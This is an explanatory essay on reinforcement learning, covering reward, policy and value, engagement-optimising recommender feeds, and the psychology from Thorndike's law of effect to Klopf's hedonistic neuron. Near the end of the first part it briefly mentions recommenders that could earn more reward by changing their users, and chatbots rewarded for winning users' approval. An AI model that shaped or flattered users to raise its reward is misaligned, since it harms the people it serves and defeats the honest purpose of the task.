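# Reinforcement learning from the psychology of pleasure and pain to engagement optimisation

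## Reward, policy and engagement: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to take by trying them and receiving a numerical reward, without being told which action was correct. The name comes from psychology, where a reinforcer is an outcome, pleasant or unpleasant, that changes what an animal does next. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists use the term for a way in which animals learn to choose, neuroscientists use it for a circuit in the brain, and computer scientists use it for a class of problems and the algorithms that solve them. The computer science meaning is the one that applies to websites and apps, whose owners have used clicks, watch time and user approval as the reward.

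### The loop of state, action and reward

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divides the world into a learner, called the agent, and an environment, which is everything the learner interacts with. At each time step $t$, the learner receives a description of the current situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, the environment returns a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and a new state $S_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats.

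In an app that chooses the next video, the state is whatever the app has on record about the user and the moment, such as the last videos she watched, how long she stayed with each, and the time of day. The action is the video it plays next. The reward is a number that the engineers compute from her response, such as the minutes she watches. The app adds her response to the record, and the updated record is the next state. Researchers set up real recommendation problems in the same way. In *RecoMind* (2025), an RL framework for feeds on large platforms, the system shows one item per step, turns the user's feedback into a reward, and ends the episode when the user leaves. The state can be a long history compressed into a short list of numbers. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025) describes neural networks that do this.

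Sutton and Barto count anything the learner cannot change at will as part of the environment, even if it sits inside the same machine. The calculation of the reward is therefore part of the environment, although it may run on the same server as the rest of the app. In the mathematics, the user is also part of the environment that the learner's actions affect, though the company may see her as the customer.

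### Policy, return, value and exploration

A policy is the rule the learner uses to pick an action in each state. Formally, it assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. For a user who has just finished a pasta recipe, the video app might play another recipe with probability 0.7, a travel film with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.1. The app learns by changing these probabilities as it receives rewards.

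The learner's objective is the return, the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less later rewards count. Suppose the reward is minutes watched and the app can show one of two videos. The user would watch a sensational clip for five minutes and then close the app. She would watch a cookery lesson for three minutes, followed by two more videos of three minutes each. The clip has a return of 5 for any $\gamma$, while the lesson has a return of $3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0$, a setting that Sutton and Barto call "myopic", the lesson's return is 3, so the app shows the clip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the lesson's return is 8.13, so the app shows the lesson. The lesson has the higher return when $\gamma$ is above about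 0.46. The user is the same in both cases, so the engineer's choice of $\gamma$ determines which video she sees.

In that example the future was known. A real app has to estimate it, and the estimate is the value function: the return to expect from a given state if the learner goes on following its policy,

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right].$$

A companion function, $q_\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Reward and value can differ. A user who watches only the trailer of a forty-part series produces almost no reward tonight, but she may now be in a high-value state. Sutton and Barto compare rewards to pleasure and pain, and values to a more farsighted judgment of how pleased or displeased one should be with one's situation. They consider value estimation arguably the most important thing learned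 from six decades of work on RL, which also produced the algorithms for it, most notably temporal-difference learning.

The accuracy of an estimate depends on the experience behind it. If recipe videos did well in the first ten sessions, a policy that always plays the video with the highest estimate will keep playing recipes, and the app will never collect evidence that this user would happily watch woodworking for an hour. Exploration means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn more about it. The simplest method is to choose at random a small fraction of the time.

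Sutton and Barto measured the benefit of exploration on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions and run for 1,000 steps. The learner that never explored earned about 1 point per step, out of a possible 1.55 or so, and settled on the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action were unlucky and it never tried that action again. A learner that picked at random one time in ten did better in the long run, though it could never choose the best action more than 91% of the time because it kept making random picks. In a video app, those random picks are videos that users have to sit through or skip. Platforms differ in how much of this they accept, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* singles out TikTok for its emphasis on exploration.

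### When nobody supplies the answer

Most machine learning is supervised, meaning that the system learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. Given a photograph labelled "cat", the system adjusts itself until its output matches the label. Sutton and Barto call such feedback instructive because it gives the right action whatever the system did. RL uses evaluative feedback, which scores the action the learner took but doesn't show whether another would have scored higher. For example, if a user watches four minutes of a video, the app gets information about that video but not about the thousands of others it could have played.

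Supervised learning can still do a large part of the job if engineers train a model to predict clicks instead of the right recommendation. They take a log of past recommendations and label each one with what the user did. Each label correctly records whether the user clicked, but the log has no label for what the app should have shown her.

### The next click or tomorrow's user

RL problems differ in how far into the future an action's effects reach. In a bandit problem, an action affects only the immediate reward. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several levers with unknown average payouts and must find the best one by pulling them. If the learner also receives information about the situation before each choice, the problem is a contextual bandit. An app that looks at the user's record, plays a video and counts only whether she clicks is solving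 a contextual bandit problem. It needs no discount factor, because the best policy picks the action with the highest expected reward each time.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the general model, in which an action also influences the next state. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a set of probabilities, where $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. This condition is hard to meet for the video app, since moods, habits and opinions affect the future and the app records none of them directly.

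Whether recommendation is a bandit problem or an MDP depends partly on the facts and partly on how the designer chooses to model it. *Selecting User Histories to Generate LLM Users for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025) uses a contextual bandit because its system selects each user independently, using only that user's features. The paper contrasts this with earlier RL work on recommendation, which mostly used MDPs.

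The choice matters more for the video app. Suppose a week of angry political clips leaves a user wanting more of them. A bandit learner will learn that she now clicks on such clips and will recommend them, but it won't credit the earlier recommendations for the change. A learner that treats the problem as an MDP with a high enough discount factor also credits those earlier recommendations with a share of all the viewing that follows, because they made her more likely to keep watching.

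The designer also decides when an episode ends, and rewards after that point don't count towards the return. In *RecoMind*, an episode ends when the user exits, so the system is trained to plan ahead within a session but not across visits.

### What a recommender system does

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user and in what order. Its uses include social media feeds, advertisements, notifications, comment sections and the video that plays automatically when the last one ends, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025).

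A large platform may hold billions of items and have a fraction of a second to choose among them, so the work is usually split into two stages. The first, candidate generation, uses a quick, rough method to cut the whole stock down to a few hundred items that might interest the user. The second, ranking, puts those items in order using a slower, more accurate model. Many systems add a final pass. *E2E-GRec* (2025), for example, describes a re-ranking stage that adjusts the list for diversity, fairness and revenue.

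The social network X offers a current example in the open. It published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. The documentation from X (2026) describes a first stage that gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the network for posts similar to her past interests. In the second stage a neural network predicts the probability of fifteen different actions for each post. They include liking it, replying to it, lingering over it, blocking its author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum,

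$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i),$$

with positive weights for actions such as liking and negative weights for actions such as blocking. The formula has no discount factor and no value function. It ranks posts by what the user will probably do with each of them now.

### Engagement as a proxy

X predicts engagement, which is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for actions on a particular item, and calls the decision to come back "retention". According to a rough calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of their behaviour on more than half a million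 videos. Even so, on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company optimises in place of what it actually wants, which is advertising revenue and users who keep returning. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that industry judges a method by its gains in revenue, engagement or efficiency. The main argument for using engagement, and a strong one, is that a click or a skip arrives within seconds for every item shown, whereas nobody has a good way to trace next year's revenue back to one recommended video.

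The problem with proxies is well known in RL. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", giving the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might learn to capture them at the cost of losing the game. Short-term engagement has likewise been a poor proxy for Facebook's own interests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which the company removed several quality terms, including its penalty on clickbait, from the ranking of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

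The gap between engagement and what users want is harder to measure, since it depends on whom one asks and when. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called the pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues dispute this, arguing that ranking by engagement encourages creators to make such content. They also argue that some signals are much better than others: a long comment or a purchase reveals more about what a person wants than a like or a passive scroll. Several platforms ask users directly, but few people receive any given survey, so the platform must predict everyone else's answers. One platform told Cunningham's workshop that its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2. Writers also switch easily between satisfaction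 and engagement, as in *RecoMind*, whose full title gives user satisfaction as the thing to optimise while its problem statement gives engagement.

### Engagement optimisation without reinforcement learning

Engagement optimisation means choosing what users see or receive so as to raise measured engagement, by RL or any other method. X's formula uses prediction and sorting. Companies can also run experiments, in which engineers show a new version of the feed to some users for a week or two, compare their clicks with everyone else's, and keep the version that did better. Here the company itself does the trial and error, with its staff choosing the actions and the metric serving as their reward. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can "maximise" a metric at four levels: in the weights of the ranking function, in decisions to launch a feature, in a team's goals for the next six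 to twelve months, and in targets for the whole company. None of these requires an RL algorithm. Evidence that a feed maximises engagement therefore does not show that RL runs it, and a platform that has never used RL may still come to favour whatever holds people's attention.

The idea of reward is much older than these systems and goes back to psychologists who explained behaviour by pleasure and pain, and to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which says that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely. Harry Klopf helped bring trial-and-error learning back into computing after long neglect, and Sutton and Barto gave it the mathematics sketched above. Web companies began to treat clicks as rewards in the 2000s, moved on to watch time and weighted predictions, and from 2018 used full RL in some of their largest recommenders. By then critics were asking whether the apps were conditioning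 their users, and theorists were working out when a recommender could earn more reward by changing its users. Field experiments have tested parts of both concerns. The same questions now apply to chatbots, which are often rewarded for winning the user's approval.

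## Pleasure, pain and the law of effect, 1850s to 1950s

Psychological hedonism is the claim that people act to gain pleasure and avoid pain, whereas ethical hedonism concerns what they ought to do. Plato and Aristotle held versions of psychological hedonism. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, considers its most systematic form to be the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, who thought self-interest was enough to explain most individual and social action.

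Bentham treated pleasure as a motive, something a person expects and acts to get. This account does not explain how people learn which acts bring pleasure. In the second half of the nineteenth century, psychologists explained this by proposing that pleasure also strengthens whatever act has just produced it.

### Bain, Spencer and Morgan

Alexander Bain, a Scottish professor of logic, set out in *The Emotions and the Will* (1859) to trace the will from its "early germs" in infancy to maturity, instead of discussing only whether it is free. As Postman summarises his theory, a creature makes spontaneous movements, one of them happens to succeed, and the success causes pleasure and a rise in vital energy. After a few such coincidences, a neural connection forms, and the pleasure, or even the idea of it, triggers the movement at once. Pain lowers vital energy and blocks the movement. Bain called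 this kind of learning "groping and experiment".

Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher, proposed a similar mechanism and added evolution to it. In his account, an animal first responds to its surroundings with diffuse, essentially random discharges of nervous energy. When one of the movements they produce brings food, pleasure follows, and a large discharge flows to the organs in use. This makes the nerve channels behind the successful movement more permeable, so the next discharge is more likely to take the same route. Spencer argued that pleasure picks out useful acts because natural selection had made beneficial things pleasant and injurious things unpleasant, as animals that enjoyed harmful things died out.

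The physiology was guesswork. Postman points out that there is no evidence that pleasure generally raises neural activity or that pain lowers it, and intense pain may well raise it. But the basic account, in which an animal varies its behaviour, succeeds by accident, and lastingly changes what it does next time, survived. In 1894 the British psychologist Conway Lloyd Morgan called this process "trial and error" when describing his observations of animals.

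### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Most of the evidence on animal learning was still anecdotal. In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), Edward Thorndike, a graduate student at Columbia University, complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times without anyone reporting it to a scientific magazine, while one that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a famous story. Thorndike was the first to make deliberate and extended use of experiments to study animal learning, according to Hearst's *After the Puzzle Boxes* (1999).

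Thorndike built boxes about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high. He put a hungry cat inside, left food outside where the cat could see it, and timed how long the cat took to get out. In box A it had to pull a wire loop. In box C it had to turn a wooden button, and in box K it had to press a platform, pull a string and push a bar aside. He used twelve cats, most of them under a year old, three dogs and some chicks. The chicks were too delicate to starve, so he relied on their dislike of being alone.

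Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach until a paw happened to catch the loop. Thorndike's cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape from box A the first time. Its escapes averaged about 64 seconds over the first six trials and 7 seconds over the last six of 24, though many took longer than the one before. Thorndike thought that the useless impulses gradually died out and the successful one was "stamped in by the resulting pleasure".

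Thorndike used the shape of these curves to argue against animal reasoning. If a cat worked out how the door opened, its escape times should drop suddenly and stay low. He allowed that a very simple act might produce a sudden drop without reasoning, but he found no such drop where the act was complex. His best evidence came from a box with a thumb latch, which the cat had to press while pushing the door. Five of eight cats got out, but only three learned to do it reliably. The other two escaped several times and then gave up, which is hard to explain if they had understood the latch.

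In another experiment, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. Although licking has nothing to do with opening a door, the cats learned to do it as soon as he put them in the box. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out. Thorndike said he did not know why. The outcome could strengthen the act without the cats seeing any sensible link between the two.

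The case against reasoning is weaker for other animals and other tasks. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler replied to Thorndike at length in *The Mentality of Apes* (1925). He hung bananas out of reach of chimpanzees and gave them boxes and sticks. *The irreconcilability of insight* recounts that some chimpanzees did nothing for a while and then suddenly stacked the boxes and climbed up, which Köhler called insight. Thorndike's apparatus offered less opportunity for insight, because in one version the string ran outside the box, where the cat could not see it. Thorndike had also suggested that apes might differ from cats and dogs, so the two sets of results are compatible. Together they rule out the claim that all animals solve problems only by trial and error.

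### The law of effect

The phrase "law of effect" first appeared in print in 1905, according to Hearst. The standard statement comes from Thorndike's 1911 book *Animal Intelligence*, which reprints his 1898 study of the same name. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it, while discomfort has the opposite effect. Greater satisfaction or discomfort changes the connection more. Thorndike qualified the whole law with "other things being equal".

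Timing also affects learning. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds. A cat would learn the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn the fourth. He also reported that an electric shock ten or twenty seconds after an act has little or no effect on that act. Attention matters too. A cat that nudges the button with its nose while busy clawing elsewhere learns less from the success.

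Bain thought a learner could act on the idea of a future pleasure, but under Thorndike's law the cat expects nothing. Satisfaction strengthens the bond between situation and response but, as Hearst stresses, isn't part of what the animal learns.

Around 1950 psychologists began to describe the strengthening as a change in the probability of a response. Sutton and Barto credit William Estes (1950) with the first steps towards a statistical theory of learning, which Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, among others, developed further. In the simplest version of Bush and Mosteller's model, $p$ is the probability of a response, and each reward moves it a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way to certainty:

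$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose a cat pulls the loop with probability $p = 0.1$ in any given minute and $\alpha$ is 0.2. One success raises $p$ to 0.28 and a second to about 0.42. The gains get smaller as $p$ approaches 1, so learning is gradual, as in Thorndike's curves.

### The charge of circularity

Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour because his cats could not report whether they were satisfied. He called a state of affairs satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to attain and keep it, and discomforting if the animal commonly avoids and abandons it.

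He did not think satisfaction in this sense was a reliable guide to what is good for the animal. Food, company, sleep and relief from pain usually are good for it, but he also listed excitement, overeating and alcoholic intoxication as "very common and very potent satisfiers of man". He added that things useful in moderation often satisfy far beyond the point where they are useful. This conflicts with the close match between pleasure and benefit on which Spencer had built his theory.

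Critics also objected that the definition made the law circular. If satisfaction is whatever animals seek, the law seems to mean only that an animal "does what it does because it does it", as Postman put it, though he conceded that this parody was probably not entirely fair. His serious objection was that experimenters usually discover what satisfies an animal only by seeing what it learns, so they can't then cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning. Thorndike's laboratory had assumed that hearing the word "right" or winning a little money was satisfying.

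The psychologist Ernest Hilgard answered the charge of circularity by saying that seeking a state and learning the response that came before it are different behaviours, so one can predict the other. Meehl went further in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), arguing that the law has content even if psychologists define a reinforcer purely as something that strengthens responses.

Meehl imagined a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze and sees that it comes to turn right nearly every time. Turning right twists the rat's body to the right and brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also takes the rat to a box with knots in the wood and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns. So far,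 what he knows concerns one rat, one maze and one response, and calling the seeds a reinforcer adds nothing to it.

Meehl then tries the seeds on other tasks, such as pulling a chain, pressing a lever or rolling a marble. They strengthen those responses too, which the definition did not guarantee. His "weak law of effect" generalises the result: anything that reinforces one learnable response will reinforce the others. His "strong law" adds that no response is ever learned without such a reinforcer. A stimulus that strengthened lever-pressing but could not strengthen chain-pulling, in an animal able to learn both, would count against the weak law. A clear case of learning with no reinforcer present would refute the strong law.

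Meehl acknowledged that even the weak law has exceptions. It would be next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box in return for food, because the urge to eat the liver gets in the way. The law also can't be used to identify reinforcers in advance for an unfamiliar species. Still, the argument seems to answer the charge of circularity. The law concerns which events change behaviour, and the Martian did not need the concept of pleasure to find it.

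### Thorndike's retreat on punishment

Around 1930 Thorndike returned to the study of learning and said, "I was wrong". His first mistake was a companion to the law of effect, the law of exercise, which held that repetition alone strengthens a response. He asked blindfolded volunteers to draw hundreds of lines, aiming for four inches each time. Without feedback, the lengths they drew most often at the start did not become more common. When he told them the actual lengths, they improved.

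His second change of mind was about punishment, which was half of the law of effect. He let chicks choose among three alleys. One led to a minute of what he called "freedom, food, and company", and the other two led to 30 seconds of confinement. In other experiments, people guessed which number or word went with each item on a long list, and he told them "right" or "wrong". In both kinds of experiment, rewarding a choice made it more likely to be repeated, while punishing it seemed to have little or no effect. Thorndike concluded that punishment works only indirectly, by making behaviour more varied until a rewarded action occurs.

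The evidence for this was poor. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the chick trials, recalled that after a punishment the birds often refused to enter any alley, and that these refusals did not count in the results. The punishment, half a minute alone, was also mild compared with the reward, a minute of food and company. In the human experiments, "right" gave people more information than "wrong", because it identified the correct answer instead of eliminating only one of several.

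The human experiments also had a statistical weakness. Thorndike assumed that people choosing among five answers would repeat a given answer 20% of the time by chance, but people have favourite answers. Suppose they would naturally repeat one 30% of the time, but did so only 22% of the time after hearing "wrong". The punishment would have weakened the answer, but compared with Thorndike's 20% baseline it would appear to have strengthened it slightly. Postman reports that researchers who measured the baseline found that "wrong" weakened responses about as much as "right" strengthened them. Thorndike's group, however, allowed for favourite answers and still found no weakening. The psychologist B. F. Skinner at first agreed with Thorndike that punishment had only temporary effects. He later accepted that it could work well if severe enough, but still advised against it because of its emotional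 and social side effects.

### Reinforcement, with and without pleasure

As far as Sutton and Barto could establish, the word "reinforcement" was not used in the context of animal learning until the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's book on conditioned reflexes. Pavlov, a Russian physiologist, had shown that a dog salivates at a signal that regularly comes before food. He used the word for the strengthening of behaviour when an animal receives a stimulus at the right time relative to another stimulus or a response. The change has to outlast the stimulus, so a stimulus that only startles or excites the animal does not count as reinforcement. Some psychologists later extended the term to cover the weakening of behaviour as well.

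In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull tried to define reinforcement. He proposed that a response becomes attached to a stimulus when the two occur together and a bodily need diminishes at about the same time. He defined a need as a shortage of something required for survival, such as food, water or air, or a harmful departure from the right temperature. Psychologists call this view drive reduction. It offered a possible way to resolve the circularity dispute, because a physiologist could in principle measure a need without running a learning experiment. Hull also addressed the old puzzle of how a reward can act on a response that is already over. He suggested that a trace of the stimulus stays active in the nervous system for a short time, and that the reward acts on this trace.

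Nobody could find the need behind many reinforcers. Rats will press a lever to turn off a light and will work for the chance to explore. Meehl noted that even the exact bodily basis of hunger was uncertain, since the evidence no longer supported equating it with stomach contractions. Hull's ally O. H. Mowrer openly brought back hedonism by declaring pleasure and drive reduction strictly equivalent. Gordon Allport objected that pleasure is at most a sign that an act has succeeded, and that the hedonists had mistaken a by-product for the cause.

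In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), Skinner avoided the question by defining a reinforcing stimulus as one that produces the change in behaviour. Experimenters find that some stimuli produce it and others don't, and classify them accordingly. He treated hunger the same way, replacing talk of an inner state with feeding and fasting, which an experimenter can control.

Skinner also distinguished two kinds of behaviour, as *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) describes. An identifiable stimulus triggers elicited behaviour, such as salivation in Pavlov's dogs. Emitted behaviour, such as pressing a lever, has no trigger that an observer can detect, and its consequences determine how often it happens. Skinner called this second kind operant. He later became known for his work on schedules of reinforcement, the rules that determine which responses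 earn a reward.

Skinner's experimental idea was still Thorndike's. Hilgard criticised Skinner for barely mentioning Thorndike, and in 1939 Skinner wrote to Thorndike that it had always been obvious he was "merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments". But Skinner had removed satisfaction from the law. Postman thought that a law without pleasure or drive reduction was a truism, because it claimed only that what follows a response somehow influences later responses. That criticism fits Thorndike's late writings, which attributed the strengthening to an undefined "O.K. reaction" in the neurons. It applies less well to Skinner's definition combined with Meehl's test, because an experimenter can identify a reinforcer in one task and then use it to predict behaviour in another.

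### Secondary reinforcers

Much of what animals and people learn brings no immediate food, water or relief. Hull explained such learning by secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus that regularly accompanies a primary reinforcer, such as food, becomes a reinforcer itself. If a feeder clicks each time it delivers a pellet, the click alone can later strengthen a response. A stimulus that regularly precedes the click can then become reinforcing too, and Hull hoped to trace a lifetime of learning back to bodily needs through such chains.

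Secondary reinforcement is easy to abuse as an explanation, because whenever a rat learns something without an obvious reward, a theorist can say that a secondary reinforcer must have been present. Meehl required the theorist to show that the stimulus followed the response and had earlier been paired with a known reinforcer. There was also some evidence that secondary reinforcers keep their power when the original need is absent, which fits badly with a theory that explains all reinforcement by needs.

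Secondary reinforcement was probably the part of Hull's theory most useful to computing. A distant reward can influence an early step because the stages in between become rewarding themselves. A value function does the same job when it assigns a high value to a situation that has not yet produced a reward but usually leads to one. Sutton and Barto trace temporal-difference learning partly to secondary reinforcement.

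### What engineers inherited

Engineers could ignore most of these disputes, because they can apply the law of effect without settling what satisfaction is. The core of the law is selection by consequences, in which the learner tries various actions and keeps those that turn out well. Selection alone is enough for a bandit problem in which the situation never changes. The law of effect also associates actions with situations, so the cat learns to pull the loop in box A and turn the button in box C. A policy has the same structure, with separate action probabilities for each state.

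The law also puts satisfaction and discomfort on a single scale, so that more satisfaction strengthens a response more and discomfort weakens it. This was never firmly established in animals. Thorndike came to doubt that punishment mirrors reward, and the effect of food depends on when the rat last ate. The assumption holds by design in a machine, because the engineer defines reward as a single positive or negative number and decides what produces it.

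That also settles the circularity dispute for machines, because the reward is fixed before learning starts. The dispute returns when the reward is meant to represent a person's satisfaction. A company that infers satisfaction from how long a user keeps watching is using Thorndike's 1911 definition, in which a satisfying state is one the animal acts to keep. Overeating and drunkenness also meet that definition.

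## Klopf's hedonistic neuron and the return of trial and error, 1948 to 1983

In 1948, Alan Turing sketched a machine that learns from pleasure and pain, before he had a computer to run it on. The machine follows a table that lists an action for each configuration, but some entries start out blank. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it picks an action at random and enters it provisionally. A pain signal cancels all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent. Barto (2019) writes in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* that Turing did little to develop the design.

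Turing's pleasure-pain scheme is cruder than Thorndike's law of effect, under which learning is gradual. A single pleasure signal makes all of the machine's tentative entries permanent, including any that had nothing to do with the success.

Working versions came in 1954. Marvin Minsky, then a doctoral student at Princeton, described an analogue machine made of components he called SNARCs (stochastic neural-analog reinforcement calculators), which represented the adjustable connections between nerve cells. The same year, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network that learned from reward on a digital computer. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto writes that he believes this was the first machine learning of any kind on a digital computer.

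### MENACE and its beads

In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie built a learning machine out of matchboxes. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moved first. It had about 300 boxes, one for each position it could face, counting rotations and mirror images as the same position. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square. The operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and played that square. After a win, he returned the drawn beads to their boxes and added three more of the same colour for each. After a draw, he returned them with one extra each, and after a loss, he kept them out.

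Suppose MENACE is playing its first game. The box for the empty board holds four beads each for the centre, a corner and an edge, and the operator draws one for the centre. The opponent takes the top left corner. The next box has three beads for each of four distinct moves, and the operator draws the top right corner. The opponent overlooks the threat on the diagonal and plays the top edge. The third box has two beads for each of the five empty squares, and the operator happens to draw the bottom left, which wins the game.

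With three extra beads in each box, the probability of opening in the centre rises from 33% to 47%, that of the second move from 25% to 40%, and that of the winning move from 20% to 38%. Had MENACE lost after the same two opening moves, the probabilities of those moves would have fallen to 27% and 18%.

The opening move gets as many beads as the winning move, even when the opponent's blunder decided the game. Such luck averages out over many games. Michie also put fewer beads in the later boxes, so a result most affects the odds of the last moves, which usually contributed most to it.

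### How the field drifted into supervised learning

Few researchers followed this line. Farley and Clark ended their 1954 paper by looking forward to systems that classify patterns and generalise from them, and they devoted their next paper entirely to that. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff's ADALINE, the best-known neural networks of the next few years, also learned to classify patterns. Both did it by correcting errors. In the Widrow-Hoff rule, each connection strength $w_i$ changes according to

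$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(d - y)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input on that connection, $y$ is the network's output, $d$ is the correct output and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Someone has to supply $d$, so this is supervised learning.

Researchers still used the language of reward and trial and error. Widrow and Hoff compared their method to a boss who keeps looking for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation". Barto thinks the phrase caused some of the confusion, because the "error" in trial and error is really an evaluation.

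Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, also distinguished between two kinds of search. Error-correcting methods solve problems in which it is clear when the goal has been reached, as when a thermostat brings a room to a set temperature. Trial and error is needed when this isn't clear. Someone looking for the best restaurant in a city can't tell from one good meal that they have found it, because the next place might be better.

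Exceptions to the drift included Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by playing against itself, and the simple "learning automata" studied by the Soviet mathematician M. L. Tsetlin, which searched for the most rewarding action. But Tsetlin's automata ignored the situation they were in, and perceptrons, which did respond to it, had to be trained with the correct answers. By the 1970s most AI researchers had moved to symbolic methods such as expert systems, and learning from reward was out of fashion.

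### Klopf's chain of equivalences

Harry Klopf was a postdoctoral researcher at an Air Force laboratory in Massachusetts when he proposed a very different kind of network. Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, began by comparing brains with societies. Both are networks made of one kind of element, neurons in a brain and people in a society. Both spread their knowledge over many elements and can recover functions lost to heavy damage, such as a head wound or a bombing campaign. Klopf thought people understood societies at least a little, so he tried to use that understanding to explain the brain.

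Klopf called two systems equivalent if they adapt by essentially similar mechanisms. His first conjecture was that nervous systems are equivalent to social systems, and he supposed that this was because a neuron is equivalent to a person. He then quoted Aristotle's remark that happiness is the end at which all actions aim, and concluded that a person is a hedonist and that a neuron must therefore be one too.

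To make this testable by physiologists, Klopf had to define pleasure and pain for a neuron. A resting neuron has a voltage across its membrane, and it receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. Signals at excitatory synapses reduce the voltage (depolarisation), which makes the neuron more likely to fire. Signals at inhibitory synapses usually increase it (hyperpolarisation), which makes firing less likely. Klopf equated depolarisation with pleasure and hyperpolarisation with pain. He meant this literally. In his view, a depolarising neuron is a unit of pleasure, and the pleasure a person feels is a pattern of such neurons in the core of the brain.

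The argument is weak as a proof. Systems with similar large-scale behaviour need not have similar parts, and the step from Aristotle's happiness to pleasure is Klopf's own. He admitted that his reasoning was less than rigorous and said he would not have pursued it so far without experimental support.

### Maximisers and steady-state seekers

Klopf's second departure was from the dominant view that living things aim for homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady internal state. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby thought homeostasis was the goal of much, if not all, normal human behaviour. A system that maintains such a state is called a homeostat, and the simplest example is a thermostat.

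Klopf argued that animals are "heterostats", meaning that they try to maximise some internal quantity, which in his theory is depolarisation minus hyperpolarisation. A heterostat need not ever reach the maximum, which moves as circumstances change. Animals still spend much of their time keeping warm and fed, because otherwise they can't go on getting pleasure. Homeostasis is therefore a subgoal, and survival may matter less to an animal than biologists had assumed.

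Barto and Sutton agreed that maximising is logically a more general task than holding a quantity steady. A device that can maximise anything can also hold a temperature steady, by maximising closeness to the set point. A thermostat, however, can't look for the best of several unknown options. They were less sure which task is more basic in nature, since an animal might use a maximising strategy to keep its food intake within limits.

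The distinction also applies to later engagement systems. A feed designed to hold viewing at forty minutes a day would be a homeostat, while one designed to increase viewing time is a heterostat, with no upper limit in its objective.

### The learning rule

In Klopf's model each synapse $i$ has a strength $w_i$, positive if it is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory, and receives impulses at a rate $f_i$. The neuron fires when the weighted sum reaches a threshold $\theta$:

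$$\sum_i w_i f_i \ge \theta.$$

When the neuron fires, every synapse active at the time becomes eligible for change. If the signals that reach the neuron over the next few seconds depolarise it further, the eligible excitatory synapses get stronger. If they hyperpolarise it, the eligible inhibitory synapses get stronger. The change is roughly proportional to the size of the depolarisation or hyperpolarisation.

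The law of effect can be applied to a single neuron. Suppose the neuron has a threshold of 1 and three active synapses with strengths 0.8, 0.6 and −0.3, each receiving impulses at a rate of 1. The weighted sum is 1.1, so the neuron fires. If excitation follows and raises each eligible excitatory strength by 0.2, the same input will next give a sum of 1.5. If inhibition follows instead, the third strength goes from −0.3 to −0.5, and the same input gives a sum of 0.9, which is too low to make the neuron fire.

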